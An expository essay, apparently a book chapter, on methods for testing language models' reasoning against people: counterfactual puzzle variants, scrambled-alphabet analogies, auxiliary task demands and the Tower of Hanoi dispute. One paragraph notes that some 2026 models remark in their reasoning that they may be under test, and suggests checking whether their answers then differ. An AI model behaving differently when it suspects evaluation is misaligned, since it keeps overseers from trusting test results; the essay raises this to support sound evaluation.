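A new version of a problem has to change more than the names. The Microsoft team was impressed by GPT-4's plan for stacking nine eggs, a laptop and some other objects. Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren't people*, reports that Mitchell made the same request with different objects, including a marshmallow, a toothpick and a glass of water. GPT-4 suggested putting the full glass on top of the marshmallow. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 had remembered a solution to the first puzzle, since the new objects may be harder to stack.

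A question's three options can appear in six orders. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* reports that models' answers could depend on the order, so it averages each model's scores over all six. A model that always chooses (a) then scores a third, the score expected from guessing. But the average can hide how consistent a model is. A model that gets every question right in four of the six orders scores 67%, and so does one that gets two thirds of the questions right in every order.

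A more drastic control removes the question and leaves only the answer options. Mitchell and her colleagues examined a system that had scored very high on RAVEN, a set of visual pattern puzzles. According to VentureBeat's *3 essential abilities AI is missing*, the system could predict the right answer without seeing the puzzle.

The Yale Review gives an example of a math problem with an irrelevant detail added. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, and a model that answers 185 has subtracted the smaller kiwis. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained such details.

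Ananya describes a counterfactual arithmetic test in which GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. Seven plus two makes 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1. Two plus six plus the carried 1 makes 10 again, so the answer is 100. The base-10 answer, 89, isn't a valid number in base 9. GPT-4 did better than chance on such sums but far worse than in ordinary arithmetic.

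Researchers can also change a few words of a story so that the right answer reverses. A model that has learned the stock answer to such stories will still give it. In a story that Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. When GPT-3 had to complete a sentence about what she believes is in the bag, it correctly wrote "chocolate". Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn. Heaven reports that GPT-3 got her beliefs wrong in variations like this.

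### Why people have to take the variants too

Suppose a model solves 30 of 40 original items (75%) but only 18 of 40 variants (45%). The model may have relied on memory or a shortcut to solve the originals, but the variants may also just be harder.

To find out, the researcher gives both sets to people. Suppose they average 30 correct answers on the originals and 29 on the variants, which is a drop from 75% to 72.5%, or 2.5 points. The model's extra drop is then:

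(75 − 45) − (75 − 72.5) = 30 − 2.5 = 27.5 points

If people had instead fallen to 20 of 40, they would have dropped 25 points, only 5 fewer than the model. Difficulty that people share could then explain most of the model's 30-point drop, so the drop would be weak evidence that the model had relied on memory.

Even an extra drop of 27.5 points doesn't identify the cause. The model may depend on memory or a cue in the wording where people don't, or it may lack some minor skill that people have. The sample is also small. If the two sets of 40 items are treated as independent samples, the model's 30-point drop has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The comparison works best when the model and the people start at similar levels, well above zero, because a model that solves only 5% of the originals can't fall by 30 points whatever it relies on.

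### Testing comprehension with paraphrases

*Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024) used paraphrases to test six models' comprehension. The models were given pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" implies both "Sweat built up upon his face" and its paraphrase, "The sweat had built up on his face", so a model that understands the sentences should give the same answer to both pairs.

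The team used only sentence pairs that the model under test had classified correctly, and had another language model write five paraphrases of the second sentence in each pair. They kept a paraphrase only if the model under test judged that it and the original implied each other. Two people checked 100 of the paraphrases and judged 99% of them equivalent to the originals. A model that changed its answer after a paraphrase was therefore usually contradicting its own judgement that the paraphrase and the original meant the same.

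Ananya reports that the models changed as many as 58% of their decisions after rewording. This worst result came from DistilBART, a small model, on one especially hard dataset. DistilBART had classified only 33% of that dataset correctly, which is what guessing among three answers would produce. Many of its correct answers were therefore probably lucky, so it is unsurprising that they changed.

The figure also counts a decision as changed if any of the five paraphrases changed it. If each paraphrase independently changes the decision with probability *q*, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵, so a *q* of only about 16% would produce a rate of 57.5%.

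A fairer summary is the average drop of 12.9% on the kind of material the models had trained on, where they were right about 90% of the time. That is still a weakness, because a model can look reliable on a benchmark and yet change its answer after a trivial rewording. But Arakelyan and colleagues didn't have people classify the paraphrased pairs, so the models' drop can't be compared with a human one. Their models were also small, trained only for this task, and much weaker than a current chatbot.

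### GPT-3 against the students

The longest argument over variants is about analogical reasoning, which means applying a relationship from one situation to another. In Douglas Hofstadter's letter-string puzzles, abcd changes to abce, and the solver has to change ijkl in the same way. Most people answer ijkm, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested GPT-3 and 57 students on a range of these puzzles. In some, the solver had to extend a sequence, sort it, or repair a letter that was out of place. The harder ones also changed the form of the second string, for example by doubling its letters or reversing their order. GPT-3 did better than the average student, mainly on the simplest puzzles.

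GPT-3 also did better on digit matrices, grids of numbers that the team modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test that uses shapes. A simple one has the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, and the answer is 6. Puzzles that were hard for students tended to be hard for GPT-3 too, with a correlation of 0.39 across types of matrix and 0.70 across types of letter string. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without being trained on them directly.

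The digit-matrix result holds for more than one company's model. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original study, confirmed it with Mixtral-8x7B, which anyone can download. But GPT-3 failed badly at an analogy that children find easy. After a story about a genie moving jewels between bottles, it had to work out how to move gumballs between bowls with objects such as a cardboard tube, and it mostly proposed elaborate methods that made no mechanical sense.

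### Scrambled alphabets and moved blanks

A model that has seen the alphabet thousands of times might solve the new letter-string puzzles by continuing familiar sequences, without any general notion of one thing following another. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore printed a fictional alphabet with each puzzle. Some alphabets had between two and 20 letters in new places, and others consisted of symbols. In an alphabet that starts a u c d e, for instance, a u c d changes to a u c e.

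On the simplest puzzles, people did about as well with the fictional alphabets as with the real one, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse, especially with symbols. Across all alphabets, people solved 75% of the simplest puzzles and GPT-4 solved 45%. The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles, where everyone did poorly, and people's accuracy also dropped on the harder symbol puzzles.

To check whether the models had simply misunderstood the fictional alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell asked them which letter came after a given one and which came before. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous one correctly 97% of the time when the letters had been rearranged.

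They also varied the digit matrices, either by moving the blank away from the bottom right corner or by replacing the digits with symbols.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

When the blank was moved, GPT-4's score fell by 33.3 points while people's rose by 5.6, a difference of 38.9 points. GPT-4 gave the blank's correct position all nine times it was asked, so it hadn't misread the grid. One possible reason for the drop is that a blank at the end turns the puzzle into a text to continue, which is what language models are trained to do. The symbols seem to have made little difference, but that version left out the puzzles in which numbers rise or fall, so its average covers a somewhat different mix of puzzles.

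The last set consisted of 18 puzzles about stories. In one, a mule finds some pears that look rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them. In the better analogy, a girl thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the worse one, a girl wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides they are probably boring. GPT-4 chose correctly all 18 times when the better story came first but only 13 times when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order.

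Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the better story often matched the original sentence by sentence, so they paraphrased it to remove this clue. GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. GPT-4 dropped only about five points more than people did, and Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge that 18 stories are too few to tell whether this difference is real. Without the human results, GPT-4's drop would have looked like much stronger evidence against it.

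Children can also solve puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) tested adults, children aged seven to nine, and four models on five simple letter-string puzzles in each of three alphabets.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
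| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

All four models scored above the children or within two points of them with the Latin alphabet, and all four scored below them with symbols. But Stevenson and colleagues limited each reply to ten tokens, so the models had no room to write out intermediate steps.

### Is the difficulty analogy or counting?

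Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the scrambled alphabets had introduced a second task. They argued that to solve the puzzles, a model has to convert each letter into its position in the list. That requires counting, which language models were known to be bad at. Counting would then be an auxiliary task demand, something the test requires besides the ability being studied.

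They tested this with an alphabet that begins x y l k w b, which two other critics, Damian Hodel and Jevin West, had published a year earlier. The letters moved by one place in half of the puzzles and by two in the other half. One version of GPT-4 could write and run computer code. It typically used code for counting without being told to, looking up the position of each letter before working out the rule.

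GPT-4 did about as well as people when it had code and significantly worse when it didn't. Neither people nor GPT-4 with code did very well, however. The error counts imply that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 one-place puzzles and 30 of 60 two-place puzzles. When the sequence had to grow by a two-place jump, it failed in nine of ten cases. It used code to measure the jump only in the one case it got right.

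Nearly half of its mistakes (23 of 50) also followed a rule that fitted the example. Suppose that exchanging the second and fourth letters of the example string sorts it. A solver can infer either "sort the letters" or "exchange the second and fourth letters", and the two rules may give different answers for the next string. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39% of people's errors followed such an alternative rule.

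Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting argument because a solver can see which letter follows b without knowing that b is the sixth letter. The test was meant to check whether the solver understands "next" in an unfamiliar order, and Hofstadter had designed the puzzles so that they wouldn't depend on arithmetic.

Lewis and Mitchell have the stronger argument for one-place puzzles, since GPT-4 could name the next letter nearly perfectly when asked. The counting argument is more plausible for two-place puzzles, because the models that Stevenson and colleagues tested were also worse at naming the letter two places away than the next letter.

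The code experiment can't show whether counting was the obstacle, because it changed more than the ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code wrote out its reasoning at length, which may have helped by itself. A better test would let both versions write out their reasoning and, in half of the puzzles, show each letter with its position beside it (x1, y2, l3 and so on). The numbers should remove most of the difficulty if counting was the obstacle, but help much less if the model couldn't recognise the relationship.

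Both sides accept that GPT-4 without code did worse than people on the scrambled alphabets, but they still disagree about whether that is a failure of analogy. Webb and colleagues hold that language models can reason by analogy and that the failures came from a separate weakness. Webb is a co-author of *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which looks for the basis of this ability inside the models. Lewis and Mitchell grant that the models may have some capacity for abstract reasoning, but hold that they often rely on narrow procedures that don't transfer to new versions of a task.

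### Recent models on the scrambled alphabet

The best current models no longer have this weakness, at least on the alphabet that Webb and colleagues used. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models 600 puzzles of each kind.

| | One place | Two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
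| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People scored 51.5% on the two-place puzzles in the earlier study, and four of the five models did better. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 89% of the one-place puzzles. A scrambled alphabet is therefore no longer a general obstacle for language models, whatever caused GPT-4's trouble with it.

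GLM-5.3's accuracy halved when the step grew from one place to two. The six types of puzzle stayed the same, so the model seems to have had difficulty finding positions. Several models also did very badly at repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. On the two-place version, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. These scores may be too low, because Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer. In the earlier study, all ten of GPT-4's mistakes on such puzzles followed a valid alternative rule.

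### When variants go wrong

Variants often change more about a task than their writers intend. A new alphabet makes the puzzle unfamiliar, but it also makes the solver search a list. Arithmetic in base 9 is unusual, and it also takes more work. Testing people shows whether they find the extra work hard, but a task that is trivial for people, such as glancing along a row of symbols, may be hard for a model.

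A researcher can look for hidden difficulties by testing each step separately, as Lewis and Mitchell did when they asked for the next letter. The researcher can also include a variant that adds the extra work without the unfamiliar rule. For example, a puzzle can use the ordinary alphabet and ask for the letter seven places ahead. If a model fails that as well, its failure on the scrambled alphabet is weak evidence that it struggles with unfamiliar rules.

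A variant may no longer rule out memory once it is published, because later models may have trained on it. Hodel and West's puzzles were public by the time OpenAI collected the training data for the GPT-4 that Webb and colleagues tested, so Webb's team repeated the experiment with a new alphabet and got nearly the same results. Long and colleagues reused the old alphabet in 2026, three years after its publication, without such a check. GPT-5.4 may well do just as well on a new alphabet, but their results can't show that.

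Researchers can avoid most of this problem by publishing the program that generates the puzzles and running it afresh for every test. The 26 letters have about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders, so no model can have seen more than a tiny fraction of them. But if developers trained a model on millions of scrambled alphabets, it would learn to handle new orders in general, and its success would no longer show that it can handle an unfamiliar kind of rule.

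### How often variants make a difference

*Do Large Language Models Possess Human-like Cognitive Abilities* (Zhong, Song and Li, 2026) reviews 101 papers that gave language models psychological tests of reasoning, memory, creativity, problem-solving and understanding other minds. It finds that models often score close to or above people on the standard versions, but that their performance often drops sharply when the format or wording changes slightly, or when they have to keep track of new information.

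They also ran their own tests on GPT-5.4, sensibly choosing for each earlier finding the test it was most likely to fail. For ten papers that had reported a weakness, they repeated the original test to see whether the newer model still had it. For four papers that had reported a strength, they made small changes to the items, such as new names, a different order or irrelevant details, to see whether the strength survived.

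Zhong and colleagues conclude that models imitate the behaviour of a thinking person without having a stable, human-like cognitive system. This goes further than the evidence, since four altered studies are a small sample. GPT-5.4 also solved 97% of the harder scrambled-alphabet puzzles, so it is robust to some changes. One of their main signs of instability is that models' answers depend on how a question is framed, but Kahneman and Tversky showed the same thing in people. A model's drop is evidence of a difference between models and people only if it is larger than the human drop on the same items.

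## Giving models and people a comparable test

Comparing a model's drop in performance with a human drop makes sense only if both took the same test, and identical questions don't guarantee that. The people may have practised first, seen pictures where the model got text, or had scrap paper while the model had to answer in one word. Differences like these can make a model look better or worse than it is.

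### Competence and performance

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define a system's competence as its capacity to meet the standard for success on a task under ideal conditions, however it performs on a particular test. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or may perform badly despite having it because of panic. Psychologists who study people take both possibilities seriously. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models mostly look for good performance without competence, probably out of a reasonable wish to resist hype.

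Researchers have made the opposite mistake with animals. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz) describes a test of whether dogs can keep track of hidden objects. The experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container out of the dog's sight, left the reward there, and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, so early researchers concluded that dogs lacked the ability. Later work showed that the container had distracted them, and other tests now suggest that they do have the ability.

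Language models can fail at adding large numbers for a similarly incidental reason. A model receives a long number as a series of tokens, which may not line up with the number's thousands and millions. For example, 1234567 might be split into 123, 456 and 7. Voudouris and colleagues report that splitting numbers from the right instead (1, 234, 567) can greatly improve accuracy, so much of the apparent weakness at arithmetic comes from how the numbers are split.

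### Auxiliary task demands

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much such extra requirements affect performance. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each.

One of Hu and Frank's tests was about grammar. A researcher can ask a model which of "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" is more grammatical, and tell it to reply 1 or 2. Alternatively, the researcher can feed in both sentences and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. The first method also requires the model to understand an instruction and match each sentence to a number, which aren't part of knowing grammar. Hu and Frank made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. For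 digit matrices and the Cognitive Reflection Test, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose between given answers.

The less demanding method generally produced better results, and the difference tended to be larger in smaller models. Where answers were right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured this "demand gap" in log odds:

gap = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂))

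Here *p*₁ is accuracy with the less demanding method and *p*₂ is accuracy with the more demanding one. A small model that scores 60% and 20% has a gap of 1.79, while a large model that scores 85% and 70% has a gap of 0.89. Testing both models only with the demanding method would exaggerate the difference in their abilities. Similarly, when Hu and Frank tested one model at ten stages of its training, the less demanding methods detected its abilities earlier.

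Guessing could explain part of the gap. A model that cannot solve the bat-and-ball puzzle will almost never write the right answer, but it may well rank the right answer above the tempting one half the time, which would produce a large gap without any hidden ability. The grammar test doesn't have this problem, because guessing yields 50% with either method. The gap shrank with model size there too, although the result was only just statistically significant. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, the relationship between the gap and model size was not statistically significant.

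### Practice for people but not for models

A test can also be harder for models than for people because only the people were prepared for it. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a test using sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", in which each verb has to agree with a noun some distance away. A 2022 study by Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled the hardest sentences of this kind better than language models did. But the people had been given instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences.

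The original result was real, but the people had been trained for the test and the models had not. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts, to stand in for that training. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any that people had been tested on.

### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for holding models to human standards without a good reason. One form, auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability. Besides task demands, they say, a competent model can fail because it gets too little computation before it has to answer, or because one process inside it interferes with another. Researchers saw such interference in small networks trained on a kind of addition. A network could develop a general method for adding and still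 get new sums wrong because the answers it had memorised still interfered.

The other form, mechanistic chauvinism, is to assume that a model lacks an ability because it uses a different method from people. A model that adds correctly with an unfamiliar but general algorithm can add. A table of memorised sums is different, because it fails on any sum it doesn't contain. This standard is sensible, but applying it requires using variants and controls to show that the method is general.

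The claim that a model failed because of task demands also needs testing. Almost any failure could be due to some extra demand, so there is little reason to accept the claim until someone removes that demand and the model succeeds.

### Ivanova's checklist

Ivanova (2024), in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*, gives 14 recommendations for testing the cognitive abilities of AI systems. In brief:

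1. Find out what the model may have learned about the test in training.
2. Consider other ways to reach the right answer.
3. Include control conditions.
4. Avoid famous items and lightly edited copies of them.
5. Check the quality of items from crowd workers, programs or AI models.
6. Test models and people under similar conditions.
7. Check whether the prompt's language, dialect or punctuation affects the answers.
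8. Give people the same items instead of assuming that they would do well.
9. Report all the settings.
10. Check any scoring by a language model against human scoring.
11. Specify which people the comparison is with.
12. Don't assume that models solve the task as people do.
13. Use several different tests of the ability.
14. Don't jump to conclusions.

Most researchers would agree with all of these, but they are hard to follow consistently in the many small decisions involved in running a test.

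### Prompt wording and examples

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, took unusual care over how they collected responses. Their software, CognitivEval, combines three phrasings of the instructions with ten layouts that differ in punctuation, spacing and capital letters, which makes 30 prompts for each task. They used it to give five classic tests of memory and executive functions to six models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

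The wording of the prompt sometimes determined which model looked better. When one of two small models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, led the other by at least 10 points with one prompt, there was a 16% chance that another prompt would put it at least 10 points behind. The average over all 30 prompts is a fairer summary than the result from a single prompt, as long as the report also gives the spread. To find out what a model can do at its best, a researcher can pick the best prompt on practice items and then use it to test the model on new items.

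The researcher also has to decide whether to ask all the questions in one conversation or start a new conversation for each. *MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024) presents software that can do either. One long conversation is closer to a normal psychology experiment, because earlier questions and answers can influence later ones. Separate conversations are like testing a new person on each question.

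Examples in the prompt can make up for the practice that people get, but they can also teach the model a shortcut. Solved examples raised an older model's score on questions like the lily-pad problem, which can be answered by subtracting one from the number of days. Under Ivanova's rule, a model should get instructions if people need them, and a model with human-level ability should not need examples if people do well without training. If a model only needs to learn the answer format, examples from an unrelated task are safer.

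### Written answers or probabilities

The probabilities a model assigns to answers can differ even when its accuracy doesn't. In one of CognitivEval's tests, models had to repeat a list of digits backwards. Qwen2-7B was equally accurate with lists of 15, 20 and 30 digits, but it assigned lower probabilities to the correct answers for the longest lists.

Using probabilities also has problems. Longer answers contain more tokens and usually have lower total probabilities, so Hu and Frank averaged over the tokens when comparing answers such as "$10.00" and "$1.50". A model might also divide its probability between two forms of the same answer, such as "5 cents" and "$0.05". Many developers don't release the probabilities, so Hu and Frank could test only open models.

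The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers are also less informative when the model reasons in writing, because the most probable answer before it starts may not be the one it reaches. For these models, the final written answer is usually the better measure.

### Sampling settings and reasoning effort

Setting the temperature to zero, as Binz and Schulz did with GPT-3, makes an experiment easier to repeat, but it can also change the result. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 puzzles that involved rearranging stacks of blocks. Its accuracy collapsed at four blocks when the temperature was zero, but not until 30 blocks when some randomness was allowed.

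How much a model may compute before it answers can matter even more. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations as often as the researcher chooses. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, "but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions it preferred "jars", and after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks".

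De Langis and colleagues had their models answer without written reasoning and excluded reasoning models because, they argue, the original experiments make people respond too fast to deliberate. In the flanker task, for instance, people press one key if the middle letter of a string is X or C and another if it is B or V, which takes them about 300 to 500 milliseconds. When the surrounding letters call for the other key, as in BBCBB, people are still right about 93% to 96% of the time. The models were right only about 40% to 60% of the time, roughly what guessing would produce.

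The argument is reasonable if the question is how well models answer without deliberating. But nobody knows how to convert half a second of human thought into an equivalent amount of model computation, so the restriction doesn't really put models and people on equal terms. The models may also have had trouble finding the middle letter, as de Langis and colleagues acknowledge. Asking each model to name that letter would check this, and testing it with and without reasoning would show how much the restriction lowered its performance.

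### Tools and model versions

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use the word "harness" for the code around a model that builds prompts, calls tools and keeps track of the state of a task. A test of a model with a harness measures the two together. The difference can be enormous. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that leading models solved about 1% of its longest problems unaided, compared with 88% when they could write and run code. If the model has a calculator or a notepad, a fair comparison gives people one too, or reports the model's results both ways.

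Companies also change and withdraw models, so Ivanova recommends publishing the materials and code and, if the model might change, the date of the test. A useful record also includes the exact model name, full prompts and replies, temperature, reasoning setting, length limit and any tools. It should include how much the model actually wrote, because GPT-5.1 ignored most of the limits Kraishan tried to set in his study of biases. Ivanova argues that basic research should favour open models because anyone can keep them and test them again. That would exclude most of the best models, so she accepts tests of closed ones for practical purposes, such as learning which tasks people can trust them with.

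### Choosing the human participants

Human performance on a test depends on who takes it. Psychologists have relied heavily on educated people in rich Western countries, and Ivanova notes that people from this group also wrote a disproportionate share of models' training text. A study that tests 57 university students compares a model only with those students. Google DeepMind proposes testing a representative sample of adults, which would support a broader claim.

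CognitivEval's comparison with people is weaker than its treatment of prompts, because its human results come from earlier studies. In the card-sorting test, where the rule changes without warning, the six models were right 27% to 44% of the time, compared with 70% to 80% for people. But the models got written descriptions of the cards, while people normally sort pictures. Format can matter a great deal, as it does for ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles that models can receive as images or text.

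The digit test has the opposite bias. People can usually repeat about seven digits in order, while the models repeated 50 almost perfectly. But the models still had the digits in their prompt when they answered, whereas people have to recall them after they disappear. The human equivalent of the models' task would be copying from a sheet of paper. De Langis and colleagues call the memory comparison inherently flawed.

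People who guess the purpose of an experiment sometimes give the answers they think the researcher wants, so psychologists often disguise the purpose and ask participants afterwards what they suspected. The written reasoning of some models released in 2026 includes remarks that they may be taking a test. Researchers can search for these remarks and check whether the answers differ when they appear. Both methods can miss cases, since a person or a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

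### How many data points there are

Suppose a model answers 20 items 50 times each and gives the same answer to an item every time. It gets 14 of the items right, so its score is 70%. The standard error, which measures how far such a score typically falls from the one that an unlimited supply of similar items would produce, is:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *n* = 1,000, the standard error would be 1.4 points. But the repeats added no information, so *n* is only 20 and the standard error is about 10 points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the model's score on all such items could easily be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

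Real models usually vary somewhat between runs. If *k* is the number of runs per item and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same item, the effective number of data points is:

*n*ₑ = *nk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of items. For 20 items and 50 runs:

| Correlation between runs | Effective data points | Standard error at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 0.1 | 169 | 3.5 points |
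| 0.5 | 39 | 7.3 points |
| 1 | 20 | 10.2 points |

Different wordings of an item are repeats too. De Langis and colleagues collected 960 responses from each model on the flanker task by putting 32 letter strings in 30 prompts, so the effective sample size was somewhere between 32 and 960. The models did so much worse when the surrounding letters conflicted that the exact size hardly matters for that result, but it would matter for a difference of five points between two models.

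Repeated runs of a model are still useful for measuring its consistency, but 50 runs are not equivalent to 50 people, because people differ in knowledge and ability while the runs differ only by chance. Testing more people doesn't solve the problem of too few items, because a thousand people answering 20 questions give a precise estimate of performance only for those 20 questions.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

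Many of these problems came up in a 2025 dispute over problem-solving. That June, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published tests of reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

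To move *n* disks, one moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked each one. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model for each number of disks, and compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning.

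Averaged across the puzzles, reasoning helped little or even hurt at the easiest levels and helped at intermediate ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to almost zero with or without reasoning. In the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the collapse, the models started to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

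In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the models were hitting limits on answer length. An earlier version put the limit at about seven disks, but it assumed that the models had to repeat the whole list of moves at every step. The corrected version allows ten tokens per move, which puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks. Eight disks need only about 2,550 of the 64,000 available tokens. Lawsen then argued that the models had chosen to stop early, and quoted one that said it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

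That may explain some failures, but not most of those in the study. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and abbreviating an answer does not explain an illegal move.

Lawsen's second objection was correct. In another puzzle, the models had to get pairs of actors and agents across a river, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those cases, but pointed out that the models mostly failed with just three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions only. The model reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

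Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, although there were few trials. This shows that they could state the general method, but it is weak evidence that they could work it out themselves, because textbooks contain the program. Shojaee and colleagues gave this as a reason for not allowing tools.

A simpler explanation of the collapse is that the models made occasional slips. If each move is correct with probability *q*, regardless of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is *q* raised to the number of moves.

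| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A constant 1% error rate thus produces what looks like a sudden loss of ability. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this with ten disks whose labels were in random order, so that memorised solutions would fail. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, roughly as it would if small errors accumulated. But an error can't be equally likely on every move, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed within 50 with 12.

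Shorter answers alone didn't fix the problem. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still struggled at around eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had two models without reasoning make one move at a time in a simulated puzzle that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, often because they kept returning to earlier positions. The researchers ran each condition only once.

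*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a more elaborate harness that did solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It treated each move as a separate task and repeated the question until one answer led the others by enough votes. This shows that the slips can be corrected, but not that a model can plan a million moves, because the researchers had divided up the problem.

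Newer models still have some of this difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview still fail on long versions of nine puzzles, including this one. However, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) finds that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds on block-stacking problems. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

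Shojaee and colleagues compared models with one another but not with people. Someone who understands the method might slip while writing out 1,023 moves, and few would conclude that they can't reason. A comparable test would give people and models the same written rules and the same notepad, and start from a random legal position so that reciting the standard solution would fail. It would also vary whether they see the position after every move or have to keep track of the disks themselves. If people's accuracy also collapsed when they had to keep track, the models' collapse would be poor evidence that models reason worse than people. It would be much better evidence if people solved the puzzle whenever they could see the disks and the models still kept returning to the same positions.

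## Examining how an answer was reached

Every move in the Tower of Hanoi left a record, so researchers could tell that some models kept returning to the same positions. Most reasoning leaves no such record, so psychologists often use a think-aloud protocol, in which participants say whatever goes through their minds as they work on a problem and the researcher analyses the transcript. Someone who gets the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong might say "a dollar ten minus a dollar", which shows how they got 10 cents.

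*Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) argues that researchers should examine how language models reach their conclusions, not just count how many are right. The obvious place to look is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer.

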